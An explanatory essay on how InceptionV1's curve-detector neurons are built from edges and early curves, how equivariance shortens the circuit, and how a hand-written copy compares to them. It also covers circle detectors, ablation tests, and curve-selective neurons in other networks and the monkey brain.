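The detector fires strongly for the arch and weakly for the line, and the bowl inhibits it. Without the early bowl neuron, the activations would be 105 for the arch, 23 for the line and 9 for the bowl, so the echo would carry over to the detector. The negative weights remove the echo when a bowl is present and reduce the detector's activation only slightly when an arch is present.

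A more negative bias could also remove the echo. With a bias of −20, the detector would not activate for the bowl even without inhibition, but its pre-activation would only be −6. The strongly negative pre-activations of 3b:379 for opposing curves are more consistent with inhibition than with a high threshold alone. One could test this directly by setting the negative weights in InceptionV1 to zero and checking whether the echoes return.

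### Rotated copies of one circuit

The ten curve detectors repeat this pattern at different orientations, and their weights rotate with them. The general name for this is equivariance. A function f is equivariant if

f(g·x) = g·f(x)

Here x is an image and g is a rotation. On the left, g turns the image. On the right, it rearranges the neurons, so that each activation moves to the neuron that prefers the new orientation. If a and b are neurons in successive layers and T replaces each with its rotated counterpart, the corresponding rule for the weights is

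W(a → b) = W(T(a) → T(b))

with the 5×5 grid itself also rotated. The connection between two neurons then depends only on the angle between their preferred orientations.

Olah and colleagues illustrate this in their article on equivariance with four early curves and four curve detectors, each set spaced 90 degrees apart. Each detector has positive weights from the early curve at its own orientation and negative weights from the one at the opposite orientation. Rotating one detector's weight grids by 90 degrees gives the next detector's grids. The researchers chose these four for their clean weights and even spacing, so the example doesn't show how regular the whole family is.

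Equivariance makes the circuit much shorter to describe. The group's handwritten version has around 50,000 parameters, but recognising the rotated copies reduces what a person has to understand to the equivalent of roughly 1,000.

A simple count shows how savings of this size can arise. Two families of ten neurons have 100 connecting grids. If the families are evenly spaced and only the angle between orientations matters, ten distinct grids remain. Clockwise and anticlockwise differences are mirror images, which leaves six grids, a saving of about seventeenfold. Two templates, one for similar orientations and one for opposing orientations, would give a fiftyfold saving, but they would only approximate the grids.

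Even the smaller savings are approximate in InceptionV1. A square grid fits exactly onto itself only after a quarter turn, so the weights for a detector turned by 36 degrees have to spread over different positions. The ten detectors are also unevenly spaced, so no single rotation turns each one into the next. Olah and colleagues also warn that one member of a family may be wired slightly differently or have a small exception, which someone who studied only the template would miss.

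The researchers also tested the idea by building the symmetry into a new network. Half of its neurons had to come in sets of 16 rotated copies, and the other half had to respond the same way at every rotation. They did not try to tune the network, and its accuracy was very poor, but the layer corresponding to mixed3b learned curve detectors and counterparts of InceptionV1's families for boundaries and fur. They count this as a successful prediction. The result is good evidence that curve detectors still form when a designer builds in the rotations, though it doesn't show how closely InceptionV1's own copies match.

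*Pruning for Feature-Preserving Circuits in CNNs* (2022) reports a related result for a circle detector in another network. The researchers removed weights while trying to preserve the neuron's response to particular arcs. Arcs at different rotations depended on separate sets of weights, while arcs of different sizes at the same rotation shared a set. The circle detector therefore seems to contain a separate part for each orientation, but not for each radius, much as InceptionV1 has separate curve detectors for different orientations.

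### Why short perpendicular lines excite the detectors

Combing can reach mixed3b through the combed edge neurons in conv2d2, but this doesn't explain why training produced combed edges. The OpenAI group considered several theories and had no clear favourite.

One possible explanation for combing is that many curved objects have lines perpendicular to the curve, such as the spokes of a wheel or the marks around a clock face. Combing would then help the network recognise common objects. But it also appears in line detectors and in most other neurons that detect shapes made of lines, so such objects can't be the whole explanation. Combing also appears in networks trained on Places365, a collection of scene photographs. This is only weak evidence against the theory, because buildings and streets also have many perpendicular lines.

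A related theory is that combing lets curve detectors help detect fur, where many short hairs stick out from an animal's outline. The network's layout gives this some support, because according to *Branch Specialization*, the curve detectors' branch also has a disproportionate number of boundary, eye and fur detectors, and many of these share components with the curve detectors. But sharing components could equally well produce combing as a by-product.

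The group also suggested that perpendicular lines increase contrast. A curve detector responds to a difference in orientation between the curve and its surroundings, and lines at right angles to the curve differ from it more than a plain background does.

The last theory is that combing is a side effect of a convenient way to wire the circuit. A line detector should fire for a single strong line but not for a texture of parallel stripes, and it seems to do this partly through weak negative weights on parallel lines to either side. The −1 weights in the invented example have this function. In conv2d1, perpendicular lines inhibit edge detectors. A perpendicular line beside a curve could therefore silence edge detectors that would otherwise inhibit the curve detector, so the two negative connections in a row would have a positive effect. The ReLU limits the size of this effect because an edge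 detector's activation can't fall below zero.

This theory explains why combing is so widespread, since every shape built from lines would inherit it. If silencing edge detectors were the only cause, short perpendicular lines would excite a curve detector only when parallel edges were nearby, and would have no effect on a blank background. Researchers could easily test this with drawn curves.

There is weak evidence of combing in the brain as well. When another team optimised images for a neuron in a monkey's V4, one of the shapes that excited it most was roughly circular, with lines sticking outwards. This result comes from a single neuron, so it is little evidence of how common combing is.

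### The many small weights

The account so far covers the largest weights. In *Zoom In*, Olah and colleagues call the early curves and lines the primary story, but they also describe a long tail of smaller connections to other neurons. They do not understand the role of many of these smaller connections, though they saw nothing in the weights to suggest a second cause of firing.

*Visualizing Weights* notes that researchers usually look at the largest weights first and at some point find it impractical to continue. The article says "We don't know" how much of the explanation the remaining weights contain, but adds that polysemantic neurons suggest they could contain something important.

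The small weights are hard to dismiss on size alone because there are so many of them. Suppose that 20 of the 256 neurons in mixed3a supply a curve detector's main inputs. This leaves 5,900 other effective weights, and suppose each is a hundredth the size of a main weight. If their signs are unrelated and their inputs are equally active, their combined effect is typically about 0.8 of one main weight, which is negligible. But if some kind of image makes them all push in the same direction, their effect equals that of 59 main weights. An unnoticed secondary function could consist of this kind of coordinated pattern.

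Many of the small weights may have no function. Because all 96 neurons in the branch share 32 bottleneck channels, a channel used mainly by fur detectors can also pass a weak signal to the curve detectors. Training would remove these weak connections only if they caused enough errors.

Some weights may belong to the known circuit without being recognisable as part of it. Gorton examined neuron 44 in conv2d1, which the OpenAI group had been unable to categorise. Her sparse autoencoder separated it into brightness gradients at various orientations, colour contrasts and complex Gabors. A weight from this neuron to a line detector would look meaningless to someone studying the network one neuron at a time, but it could carry part of the edge signal. The OpenAI group estimated that it understood about 80% of the neurons in the early layers, which left a fair number of inputs uncategorised.

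The weights are therefore strong evidence for how the detectors respond to clear curves, but weaker evidence that the detectors do nothing else. Setting the small weights to zero in InceptionV1 and repeating the tests with photographs and drawings would show which responses depend on those weights.

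## Curve detectors written by hand

If the account of the curve circuit is right, someone should be able to set the weights of an empty network from that account alone and get neurons that detect curves. The OpenAI group tried this, and Olah and colleagues reported the result in *Zoom In* as the last of their seven arguments that InceptionV1's neurons detect curves. *Curve Circuits* presented the finished version in January 2021 under the name "artificial artificial neural network".

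In his 2020 talk, Olah said that a small Python program had filled in the weights of hundreds of neurons over five layers, ending with the curve detectors. He called this a clean room reimplementation, which in software engineering means rewriting a program from a description of what it does, without access to its code. Olah likewise set the new weights without looking at the trained ones. Copying the trained weights would not have tested his understanding, because the copy would have worked whether or not he understood them.

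A strict clean-room process uses one team to describe the original and another to write the copy. *Curve Circuits* credits Olah with both working out the first account of how lines and edges make up the curve neurons and writing the network, which Cammarata later expanded. This overlap matters little for individual weights, since nobody remembers tens of thousands of them. It would matter more if the writer kept adjusting the weights until the responses looked right, because the success would then be partly due to trial and error.

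The ten trained curve detectors have 64,000 effective weights from mixed3a alone, while the whole hand-written network has about 50,000 parameters. The hand-written network therefore can't reproduce every connection in the original, but it tests whether the main connections are enough to detect curves.

### From edges to curves in five layers

The design follows the same steps as the trained circuit, from Gabor filters through proto-lines, lines and early curves to the curve detectors. Each family consists of rotated copies of one neuron, so the program needs only one template per family and a loop over orientations. The pseudocode below sketches how early curves connect to curve detectors. It uses a rule chosen for simplicity and is not the group's own program.

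```
for phi in curve_orientations:             # 0, 36, 72, ... 324 degrees
    for theta in early_curve_orientations:
        for x, y in grid_positions:        # 5 x 5 grid, 8 pixels apart
            u, v      = rotate(x, y, -phi)
            distance  = abs(sqrt((u + R)^2 + v^2) - R)
            direction = phi + atan2(v, u + R)
            W[x, y, theta, phi] = k * exp(-(distance / s)^2)
                                    * cos(theta - direction)
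    bias[phi] = -b
```

The rotation turns each grid position back by the detector's orientation, so the next two lines can use the same arc, of radius R, for every detector. They calculate how far the position lies from the arc and which way the arc faces there. The exponential makes the weights shrink with distance from the arc, over a range set by s. The cosine is 1 for an early curve that faces the same way as the arc, 0 for one at a right angle to it and −1 for one that faces the opposite way. The parameter k sets the strength of the weights, and b sets the threshold.

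For a detector of arches with a radius of 60 pixels and k = 1, the rule gives these weights along the arc:

| Early curve | Left end | Middle | Right end |
|---|---|---|---|
| same orientation | 0.96 | 1.00 | 0.96 |
| turned 36° clockwise | 0.62 | 0.81 | 0.94 |
| turned 90° clockwise | −0.27 | 0.00 | 0.27 |
| opposite orientation | −0.96 | −1.00 | −0.96 |

Like the sketch, the trained weights have inhibition from opposite early curves, and often stronger weights at the end of the arc where a slightly turned early curve fits better. In the sketch, the cosine produces the inhibition, and the stronger weights follow from the geometry of the arc. The sketch leaves out the weak negative weights that surround the positive ones in InceptionV1, but subtracting a small constant from every weight would add them.

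When the inputs are ten early curves, this loop sets 2,500 weights from four numbers, so one person can write a network with tens of thousands of parameters.

A loop like this also spaces its detectors evenly, whereas InceptionV1's ten are unevenly spaced and leave gaps. Reproducing those gaps would require listing the ten orientations individually, and the account of the circuit does not explain why the detectors have those orientations. Even an exact copy of the ten neurons would omit the additional curve features that Gorton found in combinations of neurons.

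### How close the copies come

The group showed the hand-written and natural detectors the same drawn curves. *Curve Circuits* concludes that the hand-written neurons "approximate" the natural ones across a range of radii and orientations. *Zoom In* had earlier said that the new weights "significantly mimic" the original detectors.

Both descriptions allow sizeable differences. If a trained neuron's response to orientation is a bell-shaped bump 20 degrees wide, as assumed earlier, a copy with a bump 30 degrees wide would respond to a much broader range of curves. Over the full circle, its responses would still have a correlation of 0.96 with the original's. A copy with the right width but a preferred orientation 10 degrees off would have a correlation of 0.92. Either copy would probably look like a good match on a heatmap.

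Some of the resemblance also comes from geometry, since any neuron that fires when part of an arc faces its preferred direction will produce a triangle on the heatmap. A triangle in the right place is good evidence that a hand-written neuron detects curves at the intended orientation, but not that it does so in the same way as the original.

The thin streaks in the trained neurons' heatmaps would allow a stricter test, because the simple account of the circuit doesn't predict them. If the copies had streaks in the same places, that would be hard to explain unless the two circuits agreed in detail. A mismatch would be weaker evidence, because two networks can follow the same broad procedure and still differ in small irregularities.

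### Why the copies are worse with colour and texture

The hand-written detectors lack the trained neurons' robustness to colour and texture. *Curve Detectors* (Cammarata, Goh and colleagues, 2020), which studies the behaviour of the ten trained neurons, groups colour, texture and brightness as "cosmetic properties" and describes the neurons as invariant to them. The hand-written detectors therefore reproduce the neurons' shape preferences much better than their ability to find those shapes in photographs. Of the four claims about the neurons, the hand-written detectors give the least support to generality.

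The difficulty with colour starts in the first layer. Suppose a neuron compares the two sides of an edge, which differ by Δr in red, Δg in green and Δb in blue. Its pre-activation is

z = β + k₁Δr + k₂Δg + k₃Δb

where β is the bias and the k's depend on the weights. If the two sides swap colours, every difference changes sign, so the two pre-activations average out to β. That is also the neuron's pre-activation for a blank patch. An edge that excites the neuron more than a blank patch does must therefore excite it less when reversed.

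Adding two neurons with opposite weights, as InceptionV1's complex Gabors do, solves this problem. But differences in separate colour channels can still cancel. If the three k's are equal, an edge where red rises by 0.6 and green falls by 0.6 gives a total of zero, so both neurons miss a boundary that a person would easily see. Any hand-written edge filter that gives the three colours the same weights, which is the obvious way to write one, will miss such edges.

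Le and Kayal (2020), in *Revisiting Edge Detection in Convolutional Neural Networks*, prove the general result that no single linear neuron can separate edges of arbitrary colours from random noise. They confirm it on 5-by-5-pixel patches. Half the patches had a diagonal edge whose sides differed by at least 0.4 (on a scale from 0 to 1) in two or more colour channels, and the other half were noise.

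| Network | Accuracy after 1,000 updates |
|---|---|
| single neuron | 50.2% |
| hidden layer with 1 filter | 92.0% |
| hidden layer with 2 filters | 98.5% |
| hidden layer with 3 filters | 99.9% |

It makes sense that three filters are needed, because colour differences have three dimensions. If the three filters weight the colours differently enough, at least one of them will detect any difference in colour.

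Training on photographs eventually produces something similar. Le and Kayal tested the neurons of VGG-16, another image classifier, on edges at eight orientations, using the best threshold for each neuron. The best neurons were about 56% accurate in the first layer and 60% to 63% accurate in the second. In the third layer, the best neuron for each orientation was 87% to 98% accurate.

A person can also write filters by hand that detect edges of any colour, but this takes many more filters. Each orientation needs three filters and their opposites, or six instead of two. Eight orientations need 48, which is three quarters of the 64 channels in InceptionV1's first layer. Covering edges at slightly different positions would take more.

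InceptionV1 gets some of the same benefit from the colour-contrast neurons in its early layers. The hand-written sequence from Gabor filters to curves omits these neurons, which probably explains part of the copy's weakness.

Le and Kayal also designed a unit that avoids the problem altogether:

o = β + Σ α_c · |w · (p_c − p̄_c)|

For each colour channel c, the unit subtracts the average p̄_c from the patch p_c, applies the same weights w, and takes the absolute value. It then multiplies each result by a positive number α_c and adds them up, so one channel can never cancel another. The researchers put these units in the first layer of a classifier for small photographs. Accuracy on colour negatives rose from 32.7% to 76.3%, while accuracy on ordinary photographs fell from 82.8% to 77.5%. Units like these would make hand-written curve detectors more robust to colour but less like the originals,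 because InceptionV1 has no such units.

There is no comparable theorem about texture, but the credits of *Curve Circuits* describe Cammarata's work on how shape neurons take in more and more sophisticated texture and "cosmetic" neurons from layer to layer. The trained detectors' robustness to texture probably depends on such inputs. If so, some of the many small weights that Olah and colleagues couldn't explain may keep the detectors working in cluttered photographs. This would be consistent with the claim that the neurons have a single function, but the account of the circuit would be missing something the neurons need.

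### Whether the copies went back into InceptionV1

Some interpretability researchers repeat a stronger version of the result, in which the group inserted the hand-written neurons into InceptionV1 and recovered most of its original performance. That would be a much harder test than drawn curves, because later layers would have to use the output of these neurons on real photographs, where colour and texture vary freely.

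Olah made the closest first-hand statement in a 2021 podcast interview, 80,000 Hours' *Chris Olah on what the hell is going on inside neural networks*. He said that one can start with a network whose weights are all zero, write the weights by hand, and "even splice it into a previous network" in place of the part one has understood. He called this a very high standard for understanding a system. But he was describing what researchers can now do with "chunks" of neural networks, and in that passage he neither mentioned curve detectors nor gave an accuracy. *Zoom In* and the opening summary of *Curve Circuits* claim only that the two sets of neurons respond similarly to drawn curves.

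Olah's remark makes it plausible that the group replaced the neurons, but it doesn't support the word "mostly", which is a second-hand description given without a number.

The number would matter, because "mostly recovered" could mean two very different things. A fair measure compares the network with the copies to the same network with the neurons silenced:

recovery = (A_copy − A_silenced) / (A_original − A_silenced)

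Each A is an accuracy. In an invented example, InceptionV1 scores 88.0% normally, 87.0% with its curve detectors silenced, and 87.6% with the copies in their place. The copies recover 60% of the loss. The network also keeps more than 99% of its original accuracy, but it would keep almost 99% with no curve detectors at all. Removing a single neuron hardly changes a classifier's overall accuracy, so measuring the share of accuracy kept could make nearly any replacement look good.

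Where the copies got their input would also matter. If the hand-written network processed the pixels through its own five layers, the replacement would test the whole account. If only the last step was hand-written and took its input from InceptionV1's mixed3a, the copies would inherit most of the trained layers' robustness to colour and texture.

### Other curve filters designed without training

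Engineers have since designed curve detectors without reference to InceptionV1's weights. *Curvature selective convolution filters for visual processing*, a patent document whose provisional application dates from April 2022, describes a convolutional network whose filters need no training data. The design starts from physiologists' findings about V1, V2 and V4, three successive areas of the visual cortex.

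The first layer has filters for short lines at eight orientations, 22.5 degrees apart. The second layer combines these into long lines and corners. To make a filter for a right-angled corner, the designer puts positive weights on horizontal lines in a strip from the centre to the right edge, and on vertical lines in a strip from the centre to the top. The other inputs get negative weights. Rotating this pattern gives corners at other orientations, and changing the angle between the strips gives sharper or blunter ones. A third layer combines lines and corners into neurons that prefer nearly straight, moderately curved or highly curved contours. The designer can put a pooling layer between the first two layers to make the filters more tolerant of degraded images.

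The patent's example avoids the colour problem by using only each pixel's intensity as input, so a boundary between a red and a green of equal intensity would disappear before the first filter. The OpenAI group had described its hand-written curve detectors two years before the provisional application, although the patent states that nobody had yet built higher-order features like its own into artificial networks in advance.

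Researchers studying biological vision have proposed related filters as models of the brain. In *From Neural Units to Constant Curvature Representations of Contour Shape*, Kellman, Phillips and colleagues suggest that the visual system represents outlines as segments of constant curvature, and that it finds these segments with banks of filters they call "arclets", which take their input from orientation-sensitive neurons. Citti and Liontou (2026), in *Curvature Sensitive Cells in the Modular Structure of the Visual Cortex*, place curvature-sensitive cells as early as V1 and derive their response patterns mathematically as a variety of Gabor filter. These proposals show that there are several ways to build curve detectors from edge detectors.

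### Whether InceptionV1 uses the same algorithm

The patent weakens the argument based on the hand-written network. If an engineer can design a curve detector from textbook knowledge of the visual cortex, then Olah's success in writing one doesn't by itself show that he understood InceptionV1. A working copy proves that the algorithm he described can detect curves, but the trained network might use a different one.

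*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) gives a very small example of the problem. An input is either 0 or 1. Two internal nodes, A and B, each copy it, and the output is 1 if either node is 1. The output could be explained as following A or as following B. Both explanations predict every output correctly and are equally simple, so a preference for simplicity can't decide between them. An experimenter can test them by intervening on one node at a time. When A is forced to 0, the output still follows the input, so A can't be the whole explanation. Forcing B to 0 rules out B in the same way. The correct explanation is that both pathways are at work.

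The curve detectors take their main inputs from early curves and lines in mixed3a. A hand-written network that used only lines might respond to drawn curves about as well as one that used both, and comparing their outputs would not show which design was closer to InceptionV1.

The OpenAI group replies that it read the algorithm off the trained weights rather than choosing it from all those that might work. *Zoom In* treats reading the algorithm off the weights and rewriting it by hand as separate arguments that support each other. The weights show that InceptionV1 has the connections the algorithm needs, and the handwritten copy shows that connections arranged this way are enough to detect curves. An engineer's independent design would show only that its connections are enough.

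This reply answers most of the objection. It would be a strange coincidence if the trained network contained all the parts of a working curve detector, connected in the right way, but detected curves by some other means. Still, the argument shows only that the procedure is present and would work, not how much of the trained neurons' response it produces. The copy's trouble with colour and texture suggests that other connections contribute a good deal, at least in photographs.

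Interventions on the trained network could help to settle this. In his talk, Olah presented the hand-written network alongside one such experiment, in which the group removed a neuron for right-facing animal heads and necks and InceptionV1 then misclassified animals that faced right. But interventions may not single out one explanation. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) reports that several different circuits reproduced a network's behaviour without error, and that several different algorithms perfectly matched the network's internal computation when the researchers intervened on it. A broad explanation such as "edges make lines, and lines make curves" is less exposed to this problem than a precise claim about each weight, because many of the rival circuits could fit it.

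A more direct check would use the hand-written weights for the last step only. Researchers could record InceptionV1's activations in mixed3a for a large set of photographs, apply the hand-written weights to those activations, and compare the results with the activations of 3b:379. Both detectors would then have the same input, including any processing of colour and texture by earlier layers. Close agreement would mean that the simple rule accounts for most of what the trained neuron does with that input. If the two disagreed, researchers could study the photographs on which they differed most to infer what the remaining weights do.

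## What later layers do with curve detectors, and whether other networks have them

The weights leading out of the curve detectors show what later layers use them for. In *Zoom In*, Olah and colleagues treat these weights as evidence that the ten neurons detect curves, separate from the incoming weights, which show how the detectors work. If the neurons do detect curves, the neurons they excite in the next layer should detect things that contain curves. If they also had an unrelated function, some of their strong connections would probably lead to neurons that detect something else.

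The essay reports that the curve detectors mainly feed into neurons in mixed4a that respond to circles, spirals and three-dimensional curvature, and that these neurons use them as expected. Mixed4a also builds boundary detectors and is the first layer with neurons for three-dimensional geometry. This use of the curve detectors supports the claim of purity, although the essay doesn't count how many outgoing connections fit the pattern.

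### Building a circle detector

In their article on equivariance, Olah and colleagues show how curve detectors in mixed3b combine into two kinds of neuron in mixed4a. One kind detects large circles, and the other detects "evolutes", their borrowed term for shapes whose curves face away from the middle, like a diamond with its sides pushed inwards. Both kinds take input from the same curve detectors, but at different positions.

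| Position in the window | Curve that excites the circle detector | Curve that excites the evolute detector |
|---|---|---|
| above the centre | arch | bowl |
| below the centre | bowl | arch |
| left of the centre | bulging left | bulging right |
| right of the centre | bulging right | bulging left |

A simple invented rule produces the circle detector's arrangement. Let φ be the direction in which a curve bulges (up for an arch) and β the direction from the centre of the window to the place where the curve detector fires. The weight is then

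W = k · cos(φ − β)

where k sets the strength. An arch above the centre gets a weight of k, an arch below it gets −k, and an arch to either side gets zero. Reversing every sign gives the evolute detector.

Suppose k is 1, the bias is −15, and a curve detector fires at 10 for its preferred curve and at 0 for the other three. The circle detector then responds as follows.

| Shape | Weighted input | Pre-activation | Activation |
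|---|---|---|---|
| full circle | 40 | 25 | 25 |
| half circle (left, top and right) | 30 | 15 | 15 |
| one arch above the centre | 10 | −5 | 0 |
| arches at all four positions | 0 | −15 | 0 |
| evolute | −40 | −55 | 0 |

The fourth row shows why the negative weights are useful. A repeating pattern of arches, such as roof tiles, contains many curves, but the arches below the centre cancel those above it.

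Rotating the image adds the same angle to φ and β, so their difference stays the same. The circle detector therefore responds the same way however the image is rotated, even though each of the ten curve detectors it is built from responds to one orientation. The network also uses this arrangement at smaller sizes, building a small circle detector in mixed3a and a medium evolute detector in mixed3b, each from the curve neurons of the previous layer.

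A circle detector also depends little on its input curve detectors being evenly spaced in orientation. A circle contains curves at every orientation, so a gap between two curve detectors removes only part of the total input. This may be one reason the gaps remained after training, though they would do more harm to a neuron that depends on one particular arc.

Many of these shape neurons are grouped together. According to *Branch Specialization*, the 5×5 branch of mixed4a seems to specialise in complex shapes and three-dimensional geometry, but the paper gives no count because it lacked a full classification of that layer. Bozoukov (2025), in *Uncovering Branch specialization in InceptionV1 using k sparse autoencoders*, gives examples of specialised branches in every layer from mixed4a to mixed4e, most of them 5×5 branches.

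### Neuron 4a:406 and the rims of cups

Several neurons in mixed4a also look like curve detectors. One of them, 4a:406, responds to upward-facing curves and to curves at two other angles. The photographs that activate it show the tops of cups and pans seen at an angle, which explains the responses to other angles. The OpenAI group therefore preferred to call it a detector of tilted circles.

The extra angles could come from round rims seen at a slant. A rim of radius R, seen from an angle ε above its plane, appears as an ellipse with a half-width of R and a half-height of R sin ε. Its radius of curvature is R/sin ε at the near and far edges and R sin²ε at the left and right ends. For a rim with a radius of 60 pixels seen from 30 degrees, these are 120 pixels and 15 pixels. A neuron that detects such a rim should respond to a long shallow arc and also to two tight bends, one on each side.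 If tested with one drawn curve at a time, it would look like a curve detector that also responds to curves at two extra angles.

Whether 4a:406 is pure therefore depends on the words available to describe it. It has unexplained secondary functions if it is called a curve detector, but only one function if it is called a detector of tilted circles. The group gave it as an example of how interpretability can be subjective, because abstract shapes start to turn into objects in mixed4a and someone has to choose which description to use.

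Experiments could help decide whether "tilted circle" or "cup rim" better describes the neuron. A tilted-circle detector should respond to a drawn ellipse or a coin lying on a table, but not to a cup with its rim hidden. If the neuron responded more strongly to cups than to coins of the same apparent shape, "cup rim" would be the better name. But both descriptions predict the same responses to most photographs, and if the neuron responded to both cups and coins, only somewhat more strongly to cups, no experiment would settle what to call it.

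Competing descriptions of a neuron are easier to test when they differ more. In his 2020 talk, Olah asked whether neuron 4b:409 detects dog heads or only snouts. Its feature visualisation showed a snout, eyes and fur arranged as a whole, which is evidence that it detects heads.

This problem applies less to the ten curve detectors in mixed3b, because no everyday object explains their responses better than "curve" does. It applies more to the double curve neurons in the same layer, which look like mixtures of two functions only if a single curve is the natural unit.

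### What a classifier might lose without them

A strong connection can still have little effect on the network's final classification. Ablation tests this directly by setting the curve detectors' outputs to zero and measuring how many more photographs the network misclassifies. None of the seven arguments in *Zoom In* uses this test. Experiments on other networks suggest what results to expect from it and how to design it.

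Removing one neuron usually lowers accuracy on a few categories much more than it lowers overall accuracy. *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* reports that removing any single neuron in AlexNet and ResNet18 reduced overall accuracy by less than 1%, but removing one of them mostly affected accuracy on bedrooms.

The loss in the worst category can be due to chance, because the ImageNet test had only 50 photographs for each of 1,000 categories. Suppose an ablation turns right answers into wrong ones on a random 1% of photographs, and wrong answers into right ones on another 1%. Overall accuracy does not change, but chance alone should leave about one category with at least four fewer right answers, a drop of 8 percentage points or more. Predicting the affected categories in advance would be more convincing. For curve detectors, these might be clocks, wheels and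 bowls.

*Understanding Neural Networks and Individual Neuron Importance via Information-Ordered Cumulative Ablation* (2018) describes earlier work in which removing orientation-selective filters from shallow layers harmed classification more than removing unselective ones, while removing filters from deeper layers had little overall effect. Curve detectors are selective for orientation and appear fairly early in InceptionV1, so the network may well depend on them more than on an average neuron.

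According to the same paper, removing two neurons together often does more damage than the sum of the damage from removing each alone, which suggests that they partly do the same job. Neighbouring curve detectors overlap, so removing only 3b:379 could make the whole family look unimportant. A fair test would remove all ten detectors at once, then the double curve neurons as well, and compare the damage with that from removing equally active neurons in the same branch.

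A large effect from removing these neurons would show that the network relies on them, but not that they detect curves, since removing any useful neuron hurts performance. If the losses were also concentrated in the predicted categories, that would be evidence that the network uses the neurons for curves.

### Tracing curves in photographs

The OpenAI group also built early prototypes that use curve detectors to find curves, covering two versions of the task. Aerial imaging, self-driving cars and medical research all need software that can do this.

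The simpler one extracts curves by computing which parts of a photograph the curve detectors respond to and drawing those parts as an attribution image. The lines and curves stood out clearly, but combing added unwanted short lines at right angles to them. The group thought editing the circuit could remove these short lines.

The other prototype produces equations. It excites the curve detectors by adjusting the control points of splines, rather than pixels as feature visualisation does. Splines are smooth curves defined by a few numbers, and a designer or another program can edit the resulting curves.

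The group then combined this with a way of picking out objects. Non-negative matrix factorisation approximates a table of activations A, with one row per image position and one column per neuron, as

A ≈ S · N

where no entry of S or N is negative. Each row of N is a group of neurons that tend to fire together, and the matching column of S shows where in the images they fire. By applying this to many butterfly pictures at once, the group found neurons that respond to butterflies in general. Adding them to the spline method gave a single procedure that finds butterflies in a new image and fits curves to them. A more developed version, they suggested, could turn video of butterflies into an animation.

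The group expected conventional algorithms to outperform its prototypes. The prototypes are mostly evidence of the neurons' generality, since they work on whole photographs that nobody chose for their clean arcs. They provide almost no evidence of purity, meaning that the neurons respond only to curves, because a procedure that can only draw splines will return a curve whatever excites the neurons.

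If people traced the curves in a set of photographs, researchers could count how many the detectors find and how many they miss. This would give an estimate of recall, which the labelling study could not provide.

### Curve detectors in other networks

Olah and colleagues report finding curve detectors in every non-trivial vision model they examined carefully. *Zoom In* shows examples from AlexNet, InceptionV1, VGG19 and ResNetV2-50, four networks with quite different designs. They also saw a few low-level features recur in networks trained on Places365 and in plain convolutional networks they trained from scratch.

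The essay calls this evidence anecdotal. It gives no numerical measure of how well the neurons match and doesn't report the drawn-curve and rotation tests for each network. According to the essay, better evidence would require researchers to characterise a feature thoroughly and show that the same feature, not merely a correlated one, forms in many networks. They would then have to find matching features over several layers and check that the weights between them have the same structure.

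Matching neurons in different networks by their activations, as earlier work did, can pair neurons that detect different things. For example, a detector for fur texture and a detector for dogs' bodies fire on many of the same photographs, so their activations correlate strongly. Tests with drawn curves would avoid this problem.

Distill's list still describes the first curve article as the start of a series of three, but the planned third article, which was to compare models, is missing from the list. *Branch Specialization* says that branches specialising in curves seem quite common, but the 5×5 branch of mixed3b is the only one its authors characterised carefully.

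Combing may be better evidence of a shared circuit than the curve detectors themselves. Any useful vision network might need to find curves, so two networks could both have curve detectors but use different circuits to build them. An odd side effect such as combing, which the group saw in many models, is less likely to recur unless the networks have similar circuits. Still, if combing is useful in itself, networks with different circuits could have learned it separately.

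*Pruning for Feature-Preserving Circuits in CNNs* gives some evidence about circuits in another network, AlexNet, whose circle detector has separate parts for arcs at different rotations. The researchers also tested this detector with right-angled corners. A corner's arms run in the same directions as the two ends of an arc, so a neuron that only added up arcs would respond somewhat to squares. As they expected, the researchers found parts of the circuit that suppress this response. These parts worked for corners of different sizes, but corners at different angles depended on different parts. AlexNet's circle detector therefore seems to combine oriented pieces, much as the one in mixed4a does, although this similarity is not a match between the two networks' weights.

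Networks with other designs also learn curve detectors, including one with built-in rotation and a vision transformer in which lines combine into curves. The vision transformer is especially useful evidence because it shares little of InceptionV1's structure and a different group studied it with different methods.

But all these networks learned from photographs, and the training data may matter more than the design. In his talk, Olah noted that some networks trained to play Atari games seem to learn few features that people can recognise. His list of open questions included when the same features form in different models.

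Whether other networks have curve detectors affects how much a study of ten neurons is worth. Olah and colleagues compare studying networks with no features in common to doing biology in a world where every species has completely different cells, so that studying one species reveals little about the rest. If features do recur, researchers could build something like a periodic table of them and reuse the work; otherwise, they would have to start again with each important model. The evidence makes it likely that curve detectors recur in networks trained on photographs, but it provides little information about features in later layers.

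### Curve-selective neurons in the monkey brain

The monkey V4 neurons that inspired the drawn-curve experiments resemble units in more than one layer of InceptionV1. Some prefer an arc of a certain sharpness and direction, as the curve detectors do. Others respond to a curve at a certain position within a shape and are more like the circle detector in mixed4a, whose weights depend on where each arc lies around a centre.

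Similar responses do not imply similar circuits. The AlexNet neuron that Pospisil and colleagues described responded to drawn shapes much as V4 neurons do, but it responded most strongly to long straight edges. The reviewers of *'Artiphysiology' reveals V4-like shape tuning in a deep network* disagreed about the value of such similarities. One view was that researchers could use networks to help interpret neural recordings, and recordings to help interpret networks. The other was that the paper only confirmed that any layered system, biological or artificial, ends up representing the same layered structure in natural images.

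If the second view is right, the likeness still helps explain why curve detectors form. Monkeys and image classifiers both have to recognise objects with curved outlines, and curves are a useful step between edges and objects. But that shared problem is enough to produce a likeness at this level of description, so the likeness gives little evidence about whether a V4 neuron combines smaller curves in the way InceptionV1 does.

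Olah and colleagues suggest that finding a new feature in artificial networks and then in animals would be very strong evidence that features recur. Curve detectors cannot provide this evidence because, as *High-Low Frequency Detectors* points out, they were already known in the visual cortex. Neuroscientists told the group that high-low frequency detectors might be a better candidate.

Comparing circuits is harder because physiologists can't read the weights of a living brain. Cowley, Stan, Pillow and Smith tried an indirect approach in *Compact deep neural network models of the visual cortex* (Nature, 2026; abstract in Neuroscience News' *Mini-AI Decodes the Macaque Visual Brain*). They recorded V4 neurons in macaques, trained a network to predict the responses, used it to help choose more images, and repeated the cycle. The resulting 60-million-parameter network predicted V4 responses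 more than 30% better than competing models.

Cowley and colleagues then compressed it into models with 5,000 times fewer parameters but comparable accuracy. (The news article gives the reduction as 1,000 times.) Each compact model has about 12,000 parameters, compared with 50,000 or so in the hand-written curve network, which is few enough to study how it works. The models share similar filters in their early stages, but each then combines the outputs differently to produce its particular preference. Cowley and colleagues also found that models of V1 and the inferotemporal cortex could be compressed strongly.

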